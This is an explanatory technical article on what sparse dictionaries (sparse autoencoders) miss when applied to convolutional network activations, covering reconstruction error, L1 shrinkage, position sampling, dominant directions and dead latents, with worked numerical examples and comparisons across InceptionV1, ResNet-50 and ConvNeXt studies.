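# What sparse dictionaries fail to capture in convolutional network activations

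## Convolutional activations, sparse dictionaries and the residual

A convolutional neural network processes an image through a stack of layers, each of which slides small filters over the output of the layer below. Each layer produces a large block of numbers, called its activations, which are hard to interpret directly. One tool for interpreting them is a sparse dictionary, a learned set of directions that usually has several times as many directions as the layer has channels. It approximates each activation vector as the sum of a few of these directions. Researchers hope that each direction matches something the network represents, such as a curve or a patch of fur. In practice, the sum never quite equals the original vector, and even a very close approximation can use directions that don't match what the network represents.

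### Feature maps and superposition

A convolutional layer outputs a feature map, which is a grid H positions high and W positions wide, with C numbers at each position. These C numbers, one per channel, form the position's activation vector. Each channel contains the strength of one filter's response at every position.

Most dictionaries for these networks take one activation vector at a time, so an image supplies H × W examples rather than one, where H and W are the height and width of the feature map. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) is typical. It takes the last feature map of a network fine-tuned to recognise aircraft, which measures 7 by 7 with 768 channels, and reshapes it into 49 separate vectors of 768 numbers each. A 28 by 28 map from an earlier layer yields 784 vectors. The reshaping discards the grid, so nothing records where each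 vector came from or which vectors were neighbours. Each vector still carries some information about its surroundings, because earlier convolutions have already mixed it in.

Channels are hard to interpret one by one because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) cites a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars ("neuron" usually means a channel in a convolutional network). One likely cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition: the directions must overlap, and a single decoder must still be able to recover the value of every feature to within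 a stated tolerance. The overlap condition matters because channels can be polysemantic even when features don't overlap. For example, two features at right angles don't overlap, but if their directions are rotated 45 degrees away from the channel axes, both channels respond to both features.

Their example of three features in two dimensions shows that superposition works when few features are active at once. The three feature directions are at 120 degrees to one another. If one feature is active with strength t, projecting onto the three directions gives t, −t/2 and −t/2, and a decoder that sets negative numbers to zero recovers the correct values of t, 0 and 0. If all three features are equally active, they sum to the zero vector, which no decoder can distinguish from an input with no active features. A sparse dictionary relies on the same condition, that few features are active at once,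 to recover the features.

### The sparse autoencoder

The usual way to learn a dictionary is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with two layers. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, which concerns language models but uses the same equations, the encoder and decoder are

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{pre}$$

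Here x is the activation vector, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and z holds one coefficient for each latent (dictionary entry). The columns of W_dec are the directions, so the decoder outputs a sum of directions weighted by z, plus a constant vector. The expansion factor is the number of latents divided by the number of channels. Sharma uses 8,192 latents for 768 channels, an expansion factor of about 10.7.

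Something has to keep most coefficients at zero. The older method adds an L1 penalty, the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, to the reconstruction error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

A larger λ buys sparser codes at the price of worse reconstruction. The penalty has a loophole, since longer directions allow smaller coefficients for the same sum. Bricken and colleagues close it by holding every direction at length one. It also has a side effect that is harder to remove: it pulls every active coefficient towards zero, including those that ought to be large. The TopK method avoids this. Its encoder keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero,

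$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}))$$

and training then minimises the reconstruction error alone. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) applies this method to a convolutional network, with k = 32 and an expansion factor of 16.

Three quantities describe the result:

$$r = x - \hat{x}, \qquad \mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|^2}, \qquad L_0 = \mathbb{E}\,\big[\text{number of nonzero } z_i\big]$$

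The vector r is the residual. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the average squared size of r over many activation vectors, divided by the average squared error of always guessing the mean activation x̄. An FVU of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and an FVU of 1 means it is no better than guessing the mean. Explained variance is one minus FVU. L0 is the average number of active latents per activation vector.

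For example, suppose a layer has three channels, its dictionary has six latents, all biases are zero, and x = (3.4, 3.7, 2). Suppose the encoder activates two latents, with directions d₁ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and d₂ = (0, 0, 1) and coefficients 5 and 2. The reconstruction is 5d₁ + 2d₂ = (3, 4, 2). The residual is (0.4, −0.3, 0), and its squared size is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25. If the squared size of the residual averaged 0.25 over the dataset and the variance of the activations were 5, the FVU would be 0.05 and the explained variance 95 percent. If every vector used two latents, L0 would be 2.

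Those coefficients are the best possible for the two directions because the residual is orthogonal to both. An L1 penalty shrinks them. With λ = 1, the loss is lowest at 4.5 and 1.5, and the squared residual rises from 0.25 to 0.75. Two thirds of this squared error comes from shrinkage, and one third comes from a direction that the active latents lack. FVU depends on the residual's size but ignores its direction. Without the penalty, the residual has length 0.5 and points along (0.8, −0.6, 0). Whether it matters depends on what the next layer does with that direction.

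A low FVU can also hide a large error when one direction dominates the variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a vision model in which a single direction accounts for 96.2 percent of the variance. The dictionary's FVU is 0.013, but measured against only the 3.8 percent of variance outside that direction, the error is 0.34. In a variant of the model whose largest direction holds just 4 percent of the variance, the two figures are nearly equal, at 0.43 and 0.44. These models divide images into patches, as transformers do, and the variance in a convolutional layer may be much less concentrated, but a low FVU alone does not show that it is.

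### Three networks

Much of the evidence on convolutional networks comes from InceptionV1, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, all trained on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in a thousand classes.

*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu et al., 2014) introduced InceptionV1 under the name GoogLeNet. Each of its modules runs four branches in parallel on the same input. Three use filters of size 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5, and the fourth, the pooling branch, takes local maxima. The module then concatenates the branch outputs into one activation vector per position. The module interpretability researchers call mixed3b has 480 channels: 128 from the 1×1 branch, 192 from the 3×3 branch, 96 from the 5×5 branch and 64 from the pooling branch. A feature may be represented in one branch or across several.

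ResNet-50 has a single path but adds shortcuts. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), each block computes a function F(x) and adds its input back, so the output is F(x) + x. The paper calls F the residual mapping, which is unrelated to a dictionary's residual, the part of the activations that the dictionary leaves out. Through the network, the feature maps go from 56 by 56 positions with 256 channels to 7 by 7 positions with 2,048 channels.

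*A ConvNet for the 2020s* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2022) introduced ConvNeXt, a ResNet-50 modernised by adding design choices from vision transformers one at a time, leaving out attention. The smallest standard version, ConvNeXt-T, which Sharma fine-tuned on aircraft, ends in a 7 by 7 map with 768 channels. One of the changes was to combine positions and channels in separate steps. A 7×7 filter combines 49 neighbouring positions within one channel, and 1×1 filters then combine the channels at one position. Like the 1×1 filters, an ordinary dictionary takes a single activation vector at a time, so it treats the vectors that the 7×7 filters combine as unrelated.

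### Gorton's InceptionV1 dictionaries

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on five early layers of the network. Earlier researchers had examined these layers channel by channel. Gorton wanted to see whether a dictionary would find features that no single channel shows, especially detectors for curves at orientations missing from the known set.

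| Layer | Positions | Channels in layer | Channels given to dictionary | Expansion factor | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 112 × 112 | 64 | 64 | 2 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| conv2d1 | 56 × 56 | 64 | 64 | 4 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| conv2d2 | 56 × 56 | 192 | 192 | 4 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| mixed3a | 28 × 28 | 256 | 128 (3×3 branch) | 8 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| mixed3b | 28 × 28 | 480 | 96 (5×5 branch) | 8 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ |

The training data came from ten positions in each ImageNet image, with a preference for positions where the activations are large. Gorton shuffled these vectors and trained on 5 billion in total, counting repeats. Ten positions from each of 1.28 million images make about 13 million vectors, so each was used several hundred times (Gorton estimates roughly 500 epochs). Ten positions cover only about 1.3 percent of an image's grid in mixed3b and less than 0.1 percent in conv2d0. Gorton presents the findings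 as examples from a very early report and does not try to establish a general trend. They are good evidence that certain latents exist, but much weaker evidence about how complete the dictionaries are.

### Four ways to fall short

A dictionary can leave part of the activation in the residual, contain useless latents, or split one feature among many latents. It can also miss structure larger than its input, which for most dictionaries is a single activation vector. Only the first of these faults necessarily causes reconstruction error, so a dictionary with an FVU of zero could still have all the others.

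The FVU measures how much activation is left over, but not why. The residual may contain a rare feature for which the dictionary has no latent, or it may come from shrinkage, as in the three-channel example. Some of it may be unstructured noise, a possibility Gao and colleagues raise for language models.

Useless latents may not show up in the reconstruction error. A dead latent never fires over some large, stated number of activation vectors, so deleting it leaves the FVU on those vectors unchanged. A dense latent fires on a large share of vectors, often more than one in ten, and may reduce the error while revealing little about any particular image. Dead latents can still worsen the error indirectly by wasting capacity, and Gao and colleagues found substantially worse reconstruction when many latents died. But a poor FVU has other possible causes, and only a count of the dead latents can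 distinguish those from wasted capacity.

Splitting a feature can also leave the reconstruction error unchanged. Suppose d₁ in the three-channel example is a direction for curves, and a wider dictionary replaces it with two latents pointing the same way, one for curves that open upwards and one for those that open downwards. Every reconstruction and its L0 stay the same. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which an infinitely wide dictionary with k = 1 can reconstruct every vector perfectly by having a latent for each, but has no structure. Whether a smaller split is a fault depends on the network. If later layers treat the two kinds of curve differently, two latents may be the right number.

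Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* that the standard training loss does not depend on where the vectors sit in the image. If the 49 vectors of a 7 by 7 map are shuffled, a given dictionary assigns each vector the same coefficients and leaves the same residual, so the total loss is unchanged. The loss therefore gives no spatial incentive to learn one latent that covers a whole object rather than several that each cover scattered parts of it. Their experiments on real activations use a vision transformer, but the proof only requires a loss that is summed over positions, so it also applies to dictionaries trained one vector at a time on convolutional networks. A similar problem arises with features that span branches or layers. A dictionary for the 5×5 branch of mixed3b could reconstruct its 96 channels perfectly and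 still have no latent for a feature that also depends on the layer's other 384 channels.

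## Measuring reconstruction error

Leftover activation is the easiest of these four faults to measure, but few papers on convolutional networks report the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). An FVU is hard to interpret without the L0, the dictionary width and the layer.

### Figures for convolutional networks

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, made the broadest comparison. They took the final feature map of a large ConvNeXt, which has 7 by 7 positions and 2,048 channels, and trained dictionaries of 10,240 latents, five per channel. Training ran for 50 passes through ImageNet, each supplying more than 60 million activation vectors. They trained SAEs with an L1 penalty, with TopK, and with JumpReLU, which sets coefficients below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. They compared these with two kinds of matrix factorisation, an older way to learn a dictionary.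 Semi-NMF requires nonnegative coefficients but allows any directions. Convex-NMF also requires each direction to be a weighted average of real activation vectors.

At a given level of sparsity, the SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately than either factorisation in ConvNeXt and three vision transformers. Fel and colleagues plot error against sparsity for ConvNeXt, but tabulate explained variance only for DINOv2, one of the transformers. With 2,000 latents, explained variance was 89.9 percent for JumpReLU, 89.5 percent for TopK, 83.9 percent for the L1 penalty, 67.4 percent for semi-NMF and 55.5 percent for convex-NMF. These dictionaries are 90 percent sparse. If that means a tenth of the latents are active on an average vector, L0 is about 200, which is high for a layer with 768 channels. Fel and colleagues also trained dictionaries on ResNet-50, but their tables for that network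 cover other tests, such as how closely the directions match the classifier's weights.

For a convolutional layer, Sharma reports that the aircraft dictionary has an explained variance of 0.9978 on test images, or an FVU of 0.0022. Sharma does not report L0.

The InceptionV1 papers don't report reconstruction error. Gorton reports neither FVU nor L0 for the five early layers. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* fixes L0 at 32 for the middle layers, mixed4a to mixed4e, but doesn't report how much of the activation those 32 latents fail to reconstruct.

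| Network and layer | Latents | L0 | Reconstruction result |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1, conv2d0 to mixed3b | 2 to 8 per channel | not given | none |
| InceptionV1, mixed4a to mixed4e | 16 per channel | 32 | none |
| ConvNeXt with 2,048 channels, final map | 10,240 | several levels | curves |
| ConvNeXt-T fine-tuned on aircraft, final map | 8,192 | not given | explained variance 0.9978 |

*SALVE* (2025) trains an SAE with an L1 penalty on ResNet-18 and plots the reconstructed values against the originals. The SAE's input is the 512 numbers left after the network averages its final feature map over all positions. Averaging removes any pattern that cancels out across positions, so a good reconstruction of these averages doesn't imply a good reconstruction of the feature map.

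Several papers study U-Nets, the convolutional networks that many image generators use to remove noise step by step. *CASL* (2026) trains an SAE on individual positions in a U-Net's bottleneck and reports mean squared error and cosine similarity, neither of which can be converted into an FVU without knowing more about the activations. *SharedSAE* (2026) reports an average FVU of 0.400 for one dictionary shared by four blocks of a U-Net, against 0.492 for separate dictionaries of the same width. The separate dictionaries follow the recipe of *One-Step is Enough* (2024), which applies SAEs to the updates made by transformer blocks inside the U-Net, so both figures probably describe attention blocks within a convolutional network rather than the output of convolutions.

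### Why FVU needs L0

A dictionary can reach an FVU of zero without learning anything. In a layer with 768 channels, it could assign each channel two latents that point in opposite directions along the channel's axis, one active when the channel's value is positive and the other when it is negative. These 1,536 latents would reconstruct every vector perfectly, with an L0 of up to 768, but they would only duplicate the original channels. Sharma uses 8,192 latents, more than five times as many as this solution needs.

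Only the sparsity penalty discourages such solutions, and Sharma's is very weak. The loss is the mean squared error plus 0.01 times the mean of the 8,192 coefficients. If the squared error is a mean over the 768 channels, as in standard software, then multiplying the loss by 768 gives the usual form with a sum in each term:

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \frac{0.01 \times 768}{8192}\,\|z\|_1 \;\approx\; \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + 0.00094\,\|z\|_1$$

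The penalty weight λ is about 0.00094. Activating an inactive latent whose direction has length one therefore lowers the loss whenever the residual's component along that direction exceeds λ/2, or about 0.0005. By comparison, the coefficients of the latents that Sharma examined average more than 1.5 where they are strongest. The penalty therefore does little to stop the encoder from activating extra latents to correct small errors. Sharma also describes no limit on the length of the directions. Without one, training could reduce the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the coefficients. Gorton prevents this by multiplying each coefficient in the penalty by the length of its direction.

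Several latents in Sharma's dictionary respond to recognisable parts such as landing gear and cockpits, so it is clearly not the trivial one. However, an explained variance of 0.9978 could come from 20 active latents or from several hundred. It would be remarkable with 20, but with several hundred it would mostly show that 8,192 directions can describe a 768-dimensional space. The data may also have been easy to reconstruct, because every image is a cropped photograph of an aircraft.

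*Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) varies the penalty weight λ for a vision transformer version of CLIP, which matches images with captions. Lowering λ from 0.03 to 0.003 cut the FVU from 0.154 to 0.003, a factor of about 50. Over the same range, the sparsity score, where higher means sparser, fell from 0.908 to 0.629. Lowering λ further to 0.001 reduced the score to 0.366 but raised the FVU slightly to 0.009, so a denser code doesn't guarantee a better reconstruction in practice.

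Width may matter less than L0. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies vectors that summarise satellite observations of each patch of ground. With L0 at 16, increasing the number of latents from 512 to 2,048 changed the explained variance by less than one percentage point. Activations from an image classifier are a different kind of data, and a convolutional layer might need more latents. As a control, the paper also tests a dictionary whose directions stay fixed during training. At an L0 of 16, the fixed directions explain 78 percent of the variance and learned directions explain 97.3 percent, so an explained variance of 80 percent on such data would be weak evidence of learned features.

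Something similar happens in U-Nets when the reconstruction can draw on more than the latents. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) predicts how activations in Stable Diffusion 1.5 change from one denoising step to the next, and uses the latents for what this prediction misses. Under one evaluation method, the predicted dynamics alone explain 0.67 of the variance at later steps, so crediting the latents with all of the explained variance would greatly overstate their contribution.

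### Shrinkage under the L1 penalty

The error that shrinkage adds follows a simple formula. Consider one latent whose direction has length one, at right angles to the other active directions. Let a be the coefficient that minimises the squared error. The penalised loss, (a − z)² + λz plus a constant, is lowest at

$$z^{*} = \max\left(a - \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\; 0\right)$$

Each latent that stays active therefore adds λ²/4 to the squared residual. With λ = 1 and two active latents, the total is 0.5, which matches the increase in the three-channel example. Strong and weak active coefficients shrink by the same amount, so weak ones lose a larger fraction of their value. A coefficient of 5 falls by 10 percent, a coefficient of 1 falls by half, and a coefficient of 0.4 becomes zero.

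A simple test separates shrinkage from missing features. Shrinkage leaves a residual along directions that are already active, so keeping the same latents active and recomputing their coefficients by least squares removes it. The resulting drop in FVU measures the error due to shrinkage. Reducing the remaining error requires other latents or other directions. Neither Gorton nor Sharma reports this test, though both used an L1 penalty.

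In Fel and colleagues' DINOv2 results, the L1 dictionary explains 5.6 percentage points less of the variance than the TopK one and 6.0 points less than the JumpReLU one. TopK and JumpReLU don't penalise the size of active coefficients, so shrinkage is a likely cause of the gap. It may not be the only cause, since the three methods also learn different directions.

Shrinkage is negligible for Sharma's dictionary because its penalty is weak, which is also why its sparsity is in doubt. With λ at about 0.00094 and directions of length one, each coefficient shrinks by less than 0.0005.

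### Uneven positions

To save computation, Gorton sampled positions in InceptionV1's feature maps with probability proportional to the size of their activations, since most positions have small activations, for instance because they show background. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* goes further and keeps only the ten positions with the longest activation vectors. Its layers have 14 by 14 maps, so the training data leaves out about 95 percent of the positions in each image.

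In earlier work on the same network, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) sampled differently. For *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, they took one random position from each of a million images, avoiding the border. They chose positions at random to get a representative sample, since always taking the centre would have favoured whatever photographers tend to put there.

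Favouring large activations is a reasonable way to find latents for objects, but the resulting dictionary has had little practice on background. An FVU from the same sample would also reveal little about how badly it does there. Sampling every position equally fixes only part of this, because FVU gives more weight to positions with high variance. Suppose 80 percent of positions are background and the rest show objects, with the same mean activation in both groups:

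| Positions | Share | Variance | FVU | Mean squared residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 80% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Objects | 20% | 20 | 0.05 | 1 |
| All | 100% | 4.8 | 0.125 | 0.6 |

The dictionary fails to reconstruct half of the variance at four out of five positions, even though the total FVU is only 0.6 / 4.8 = 0.125.

Sampling vectors by size lowers the FVU further, even though the dictionary is the same. Suppose the mean is zero and every vector in a group has the same length, 1 for background and √20 ≈ 4.5 for objects. A sample in proportion to length would then be 47 percent background and 53 percent objects, and the FVU would fall from 0.125 to 0.069. A sample of only the longest vectors would give 0.05.

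L1 shrinkage alone can make relative reconstruction error higher on background than on objects. With λ = 1 and one active latent per position, shrinkage adds 0.25 to the squared residual at every position. That is 25 percent of a background variance of 1, but only about 1 percent of an object variance of 20.

*Beyond Semantics* (2026) measures the effect in twelve vision transformers that have unusually long activation vectors at some positions. In all twelve, the FVU is lower on these outliers than over all positions. For DINOv2-B it is 0.001 on the outliers and 0.039 overall, so it must be above 0.039 on ordinary positions. Cosine similarity, which ignores a vector's length, indicates worse reconstruction. It averages 0.911 over all positions, and at that value the residual holds at least 17 percent of the vector's squared length. An average L0 can also be misleading, since L0 is 7.3 on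 the outliers and 29.4 overall.

Not every network has this problem. Fel and colleagues trained a dictionary on a version of DINOv2 with registers, extra tokens that take over the role of the outlier positions, and found that the error was even across the image. Neither InceptionV1 paper reports the error for small activations, so how uneven it is in convolutional networks remains an open question. Short vectors contribute little in a network that averages its final feature map, so a poor reconstruction of the background might barely change the predicted class. It would matter much more to someone who wants to list everything the layer represents.

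### A dominant direction

Variance can be concentrated in one direction as well as in a few positions. If a direction holds a share w₁ of the variance, the FVU splits exactly into two parts:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{total} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_1 + (1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{content}$$

Here FVU₁ is the error along that direction as a fraction of the variance along it, and FVU_content is the same ratio for everything else. A dictionary usually reconstructs a dominant direction almost perfectly because this greatly reduces the loss. The content FVU is then roughly the total FVU divided by 1 − w₁. In the vision model described earlier, w₁ is 0.962 and the total FVU is 0.013, so the content FVU is about 26 times higher, at 0.34.

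That model is DINOv2-base, studied in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, and the dictionary has 6,144 latents and an L0 of 32 at layer 8. The dominance is associated with a few patches whose activations are up to 57 times the median length. Redirecting the output of the neurons responsible into a register makes the direction less dominant without retraining the transformer. With two neurons redirected, the direction's share falls to 76 percent, and a new dictionary has a total FVU of 0.085 and a content FVU of 0.35. With 50 redirected, the share is 4 percent, the total FVU is 0.41 and the content FVU is 0.43. The total FVU is then more than thirty times its value before any redirection, while the error outside the dominant direction has grown by only a quarter.

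That work covers only language models and versions of DINOv2, not convolutional networks. The problem may be smaller in convolutional networks, because transformers seem to use their high-norm patches as storage that attention can read from anywhere in the image, and convolutional networks have no attention. But the formula holds for any layer, and finding w₁ takes only the covariance matrix of the activations, so its result would be easy to report.

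The formula also limits how much error a dominant direction could mask in Sharma's result. If one direction held 90 percent of the variance, the content FVU could be at most 0.022, which is still very low. It could reach 0.22 only if that share were 99 percent. The missing L0 is a bigger concern for this dictionary.

Rescaling the activations also changes the FVU. Fel and colleagues standardise theirs, which normally means giving every channel a mean of zero and a variance of one. Suppose one channel has variance 100 and a squared error of 1, and another has variance 1 and a squared error of 0.5. The raw FVU is 1.5 / 101, or about 0.015. After standardisation, the same reconstruction has an FVU of (0.01 + 0.5) / 2, or about 0.26. Standardising keeps any single channel from dominating, although a direction spread over many correlated channels still can. *SharedSAE* also computes its 0.400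 on normalised activations. That figure would not be comparable with Sharma's 0.0022, which comes from activations with only the mean removed, even if the two networks were alike.

### Equal error with different directions

When two dictionaries are compared on the same layer, with the same L0 and activation scaling, the one with the higher FVU misses more of the variance in the activations. Its directions may still be closer to the network's own features.

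Dey and colleagues provide a clear example, though their methods aren't sparse. Principal component analysis (PCA) chooses the directions that minimise squared error for a given number of components. Independent component analysis (ICA) chooses directions to make their coefficients statistically independent. The software Dey and colleagues used normally starts ICA by reducing the data to its leading principal components and then finds new directions within that space, so the two methods reconstruct the data equally well.

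The researchers first tested ICA and PCA on an artificial set of 28 edge filters that varied in frequency, angle and phase. With three components, ICA recovered all three properties. PCA missed angle, even with six components. In the first layer of InceptionV1, earlier research had led the researchers to expect seven properties, such as edge angle and blue–red contrast. With 16 components, ICA found all seven and PCA found five. In the next layer, ICA again found all seven and PCA found six. Reconstruction error could not have distinguished the two methods. The researchers judged the matches by eye and knew what they hoped to see, so the exact counts deserve some caution.

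Sparse dictionaries with nearly equal reconstruction errors can have different directions. Fel and colleagues' method keeps each direction close to a weighted average of real activation vectors. On DINOv2, it explains 89.3 percent of the variance, compared with 89.5 percent for an ordinary TopK dictionary, but its directions change far less from one training run to the next.

FVU also does not measure how the residuals at different positions combine. ResNet-50 averages the 49 activation vectors of its final feature map before classifying an image. If the 49 residuals are unrelated and zero on average, their mean is typically a seventh as long as a single residual. Identical residuals do not cancel, so their effect on the class scores can be about seven times as large at the same FVU.

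## Counting dead and dense latents

A dictionary with 8,000 latents might use only 2,000 of them, or rely heavily on a few that fire almost everywhere, whatever its FVU. Counting how often each latent fires would reveal both problems. The two InceptionV1 papers report no such counts, so most of the evidence comes from language models and vision transformers.

### Why latents die

Training changes a latent only through gradients. Let latent i have encoder weights w_i, direction d_i and coefficient z_i, and let r be the residual. For one activation vector x, the gradients of the squared error are

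$$\frac{\partial \|r\|^2}{\partial d_i} = -2\,z_i\,r, \qquad \frac{\partial \|r\|^2}{\partial w_i} = \begin{cases} -2\,(d_i \cdot r)\,(x-b_{pre}) & \text{if latent } i \text{ is active}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the latent is inactive, z_i is zero and both gradients vanish. A latent that is inactive on every vector therefore gets no update, even if its direction would explain much of the residual. It can become active again only if something else changes, such as the constant vector b_pre or the coefficients of the latents that outrank it.

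Bricken and colleagues periodically restart dead latents, a step called resampling. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) gives the procedure for a TopK dictionary. For each latent that has not fired, the algorithm draws a random activation vector and computes the residual left by the current dictionary's reconstruction. It scales the residual to length one and makes it the latent's new direction. It then sets the latent's encoder weights to a tenth of this vector and its encoder bias to zero.

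In the three-channel example, the residual (0.4, −0.3, 0) would give a dead latent the direction (0.8, −0.6, 0) and the encoder weights (0.08, −0.06, 0). Its coefficient on that vector would be 0.05, compared with 5 and 2 for the two active latents. With a ReLU encoder, 0.05 is enough for the latent to activate and start training. With TopK and k = 2, the latent would stay inactive until its coefficient was among the two largest on some other vector.

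An auxiliary loss works continuously instead. It asks the dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones missed:

$$\mathcal{L}_{aux} = \|r - W_{dec}\,z_{dead}\|^2$$

Here z_dead keeps the largest encoder values among the dead latents and sets everything else to zero. *SPARC* (2025), which trains dictionaries on two vision transformers, keeps the 64 largest values and adds the resulting auxiliary term to the main loss with a weight of 1/32. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, keep half as many values as there are channels and reduce the auxiliary term when few latents are dead.

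*Explanations that Transfer* (2026) trained dictionaries of 9,216 latents on text embeddings, with 64 active at a time (k = 64). The auxiliary loss cut the share of dead latents from 29.4 to 0.4 percent. Allowing more active latents without the auxiliary loss also reduced the share, to 14.1 percent at k = 128 and 4.1 percent at k = 256.

The remaining remedy is to initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, as Gao and colleagues do, so that each latent initially responds to the direction it writes. The two sets of weights can then diverge during training, unless they are tied to keep them equal. Neither initialization nor tying gives any gradient to a latent that is inactive everywhere, so they can prevent deaths but not reverse them.

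In language models, Gao and colleagues found up to 90 percent of latents dead without these measures. They count a latent as dead if it does not activate in 10 million tokens. With the auxiliary loss and the transposed start, 7 percent were dead in a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4, which is still more than a million latents. They also cite a dictionary of 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet, of which only 12 million were alive. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) also uses a window of 10 million activation vectors, and finds at most 3 dead latents out of 16,384.

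### Activation outliers

The same recipe can work on one network and fail on another. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, found almost no dead latents on GPT-2 and more than 70 percent on the protein model AlphaFold3. They trace the difference to the mean activation μ. Before training, when the biases are zero, the encoder's value for latent i is

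$$w_i \cdot x = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x-\mu)$$

The first term is the same for every input, and it dominates when μ is large compared with the variation around it. Latents that point away from μ then never fire, and latents that point strongly towards it always do. With TopK, the latents most aligned with μ are selected for every input, so many latents with positive values die as well.

Simon and colleagues measure the imbalance with γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where σ holds the standard deviation of each channel. For a ReLU encoder with random starting weights, they derive the share of latents that no vector in the sample activates:

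$$P(\text{dead}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and C is about 4.26 for a sample of 100,000 vectors. The formula gives a dead share of about one latent in 100,000 at γ = 1, 20 percent at γ = 5, and 34 percent at γ = 10. The share approaches one half as γ grows. For TopK, it approaches 1 − k/n, where k is the number of active latents and n is the total number. With 64 active out of 8,192, that limit is 99.2 percent. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the rank correlation between γ and the initial death rate was 0.82 for ReLU-type death and 0.89 for TopK-type death.

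The auxiliary loss can't fix this by itself. It applies a ReLU to the dead latents' values, so those with negative values still get no gradient until b_pre learns the mean, which is slow when the mean is large. In synthetic data with γ of 30 or more, 75 to 90 percent of latents were still dead after 2 million training steps. Subtracting the mean beforehand (centring) solves the problem immediately. In AlphaFold3, it cut the share of initially dead latents from 98 percent to under 5 percent. Centring is not enough when a few directions account for nearly all the variance. In the genomic model Evo1, 4 of 4,096 principal components account for 99 percent of the variance, and about 58 percent of latents were dead after training even with centring.

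The vision models in this work are transformers, so γ for InceptionV1 or ResNet-50 is unknown. A rough calculation suggests that it may be small. Suppose a channel is zero except with probability p, and its positive values follow an exponential distribution. The ratio of its mean to its standard deviation is then √(p/(2 − p)), which never exceeds 1. A well-studied curve neuron in mixed3b fits this pattern and fires in 11 percent of cases, which gives a ratio of 0.24. If most channels in a layer behave this way, outliers should cause very few dead latents, though a few channels that are always on and nearly constant would be enough to change that. The calculation doesn't apply to ConvNeXt, which has no ReLU at the end of its blocks, but Sharma centred the aircraft activations, which removed this cause of dead latents.

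### Latents that fire rarely

Some latents counted as dead still fire, but rarely. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained dictionaries on synthetic data, where they knew all 16,384 true features. When L0 was as low as 15, two variants of TopK had more dead latents despite the auxiliary loss. These latents still fired occasionally, but far too rarely for the test window to detect. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that training had settled into a poor solution.

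A latent that fires once in 50 million vectors may be a useful detector for something rare, or it may be junk. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* found a cluster of junk latents in a dictionary trained on a language model. They had extremely low firing rates and all represented the same feature. None of the latents were truly dead, so a count of dead latents would not have revealed the problem.

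The choice of window also changes the count. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses windows of 10,000 training steps, which cover 10 to 50 million tokens, and warns that counting within a single batch marks rare features as dead. *SPARC* reinitialises any latent that fires on fewer than one input in 1,000 for more than 1,000 consecutive steps. This rule could easily reinitialise a latent that detects a single dog breed perfectly.

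### What the convolutional studies report

Gorton gives no count of dead latents for the five early layers of InceptionV1, and comments on them only in a footnote, which notes that a choice in the training set-up "seemed to help avoid dead neurons". The set-up doesn't fix the length of the directions, scales the penalty to match, and favours positions with large activations. Either choice could plausibly help, but without a count we can't tell how much.

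In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov studies mixed4a to mixed4e using TopK dictionaries with tied weights. Bozoukov chose this design to limit dead latents, arguing that a standard L1 dictionary would have too many for a search of these layers. Bozoukov trained each dictionary on about a billion activation vectors, which is nearly 80 passes through ImageNet at ten vectors per image. The paper doesn't report how many latents were dead after training.

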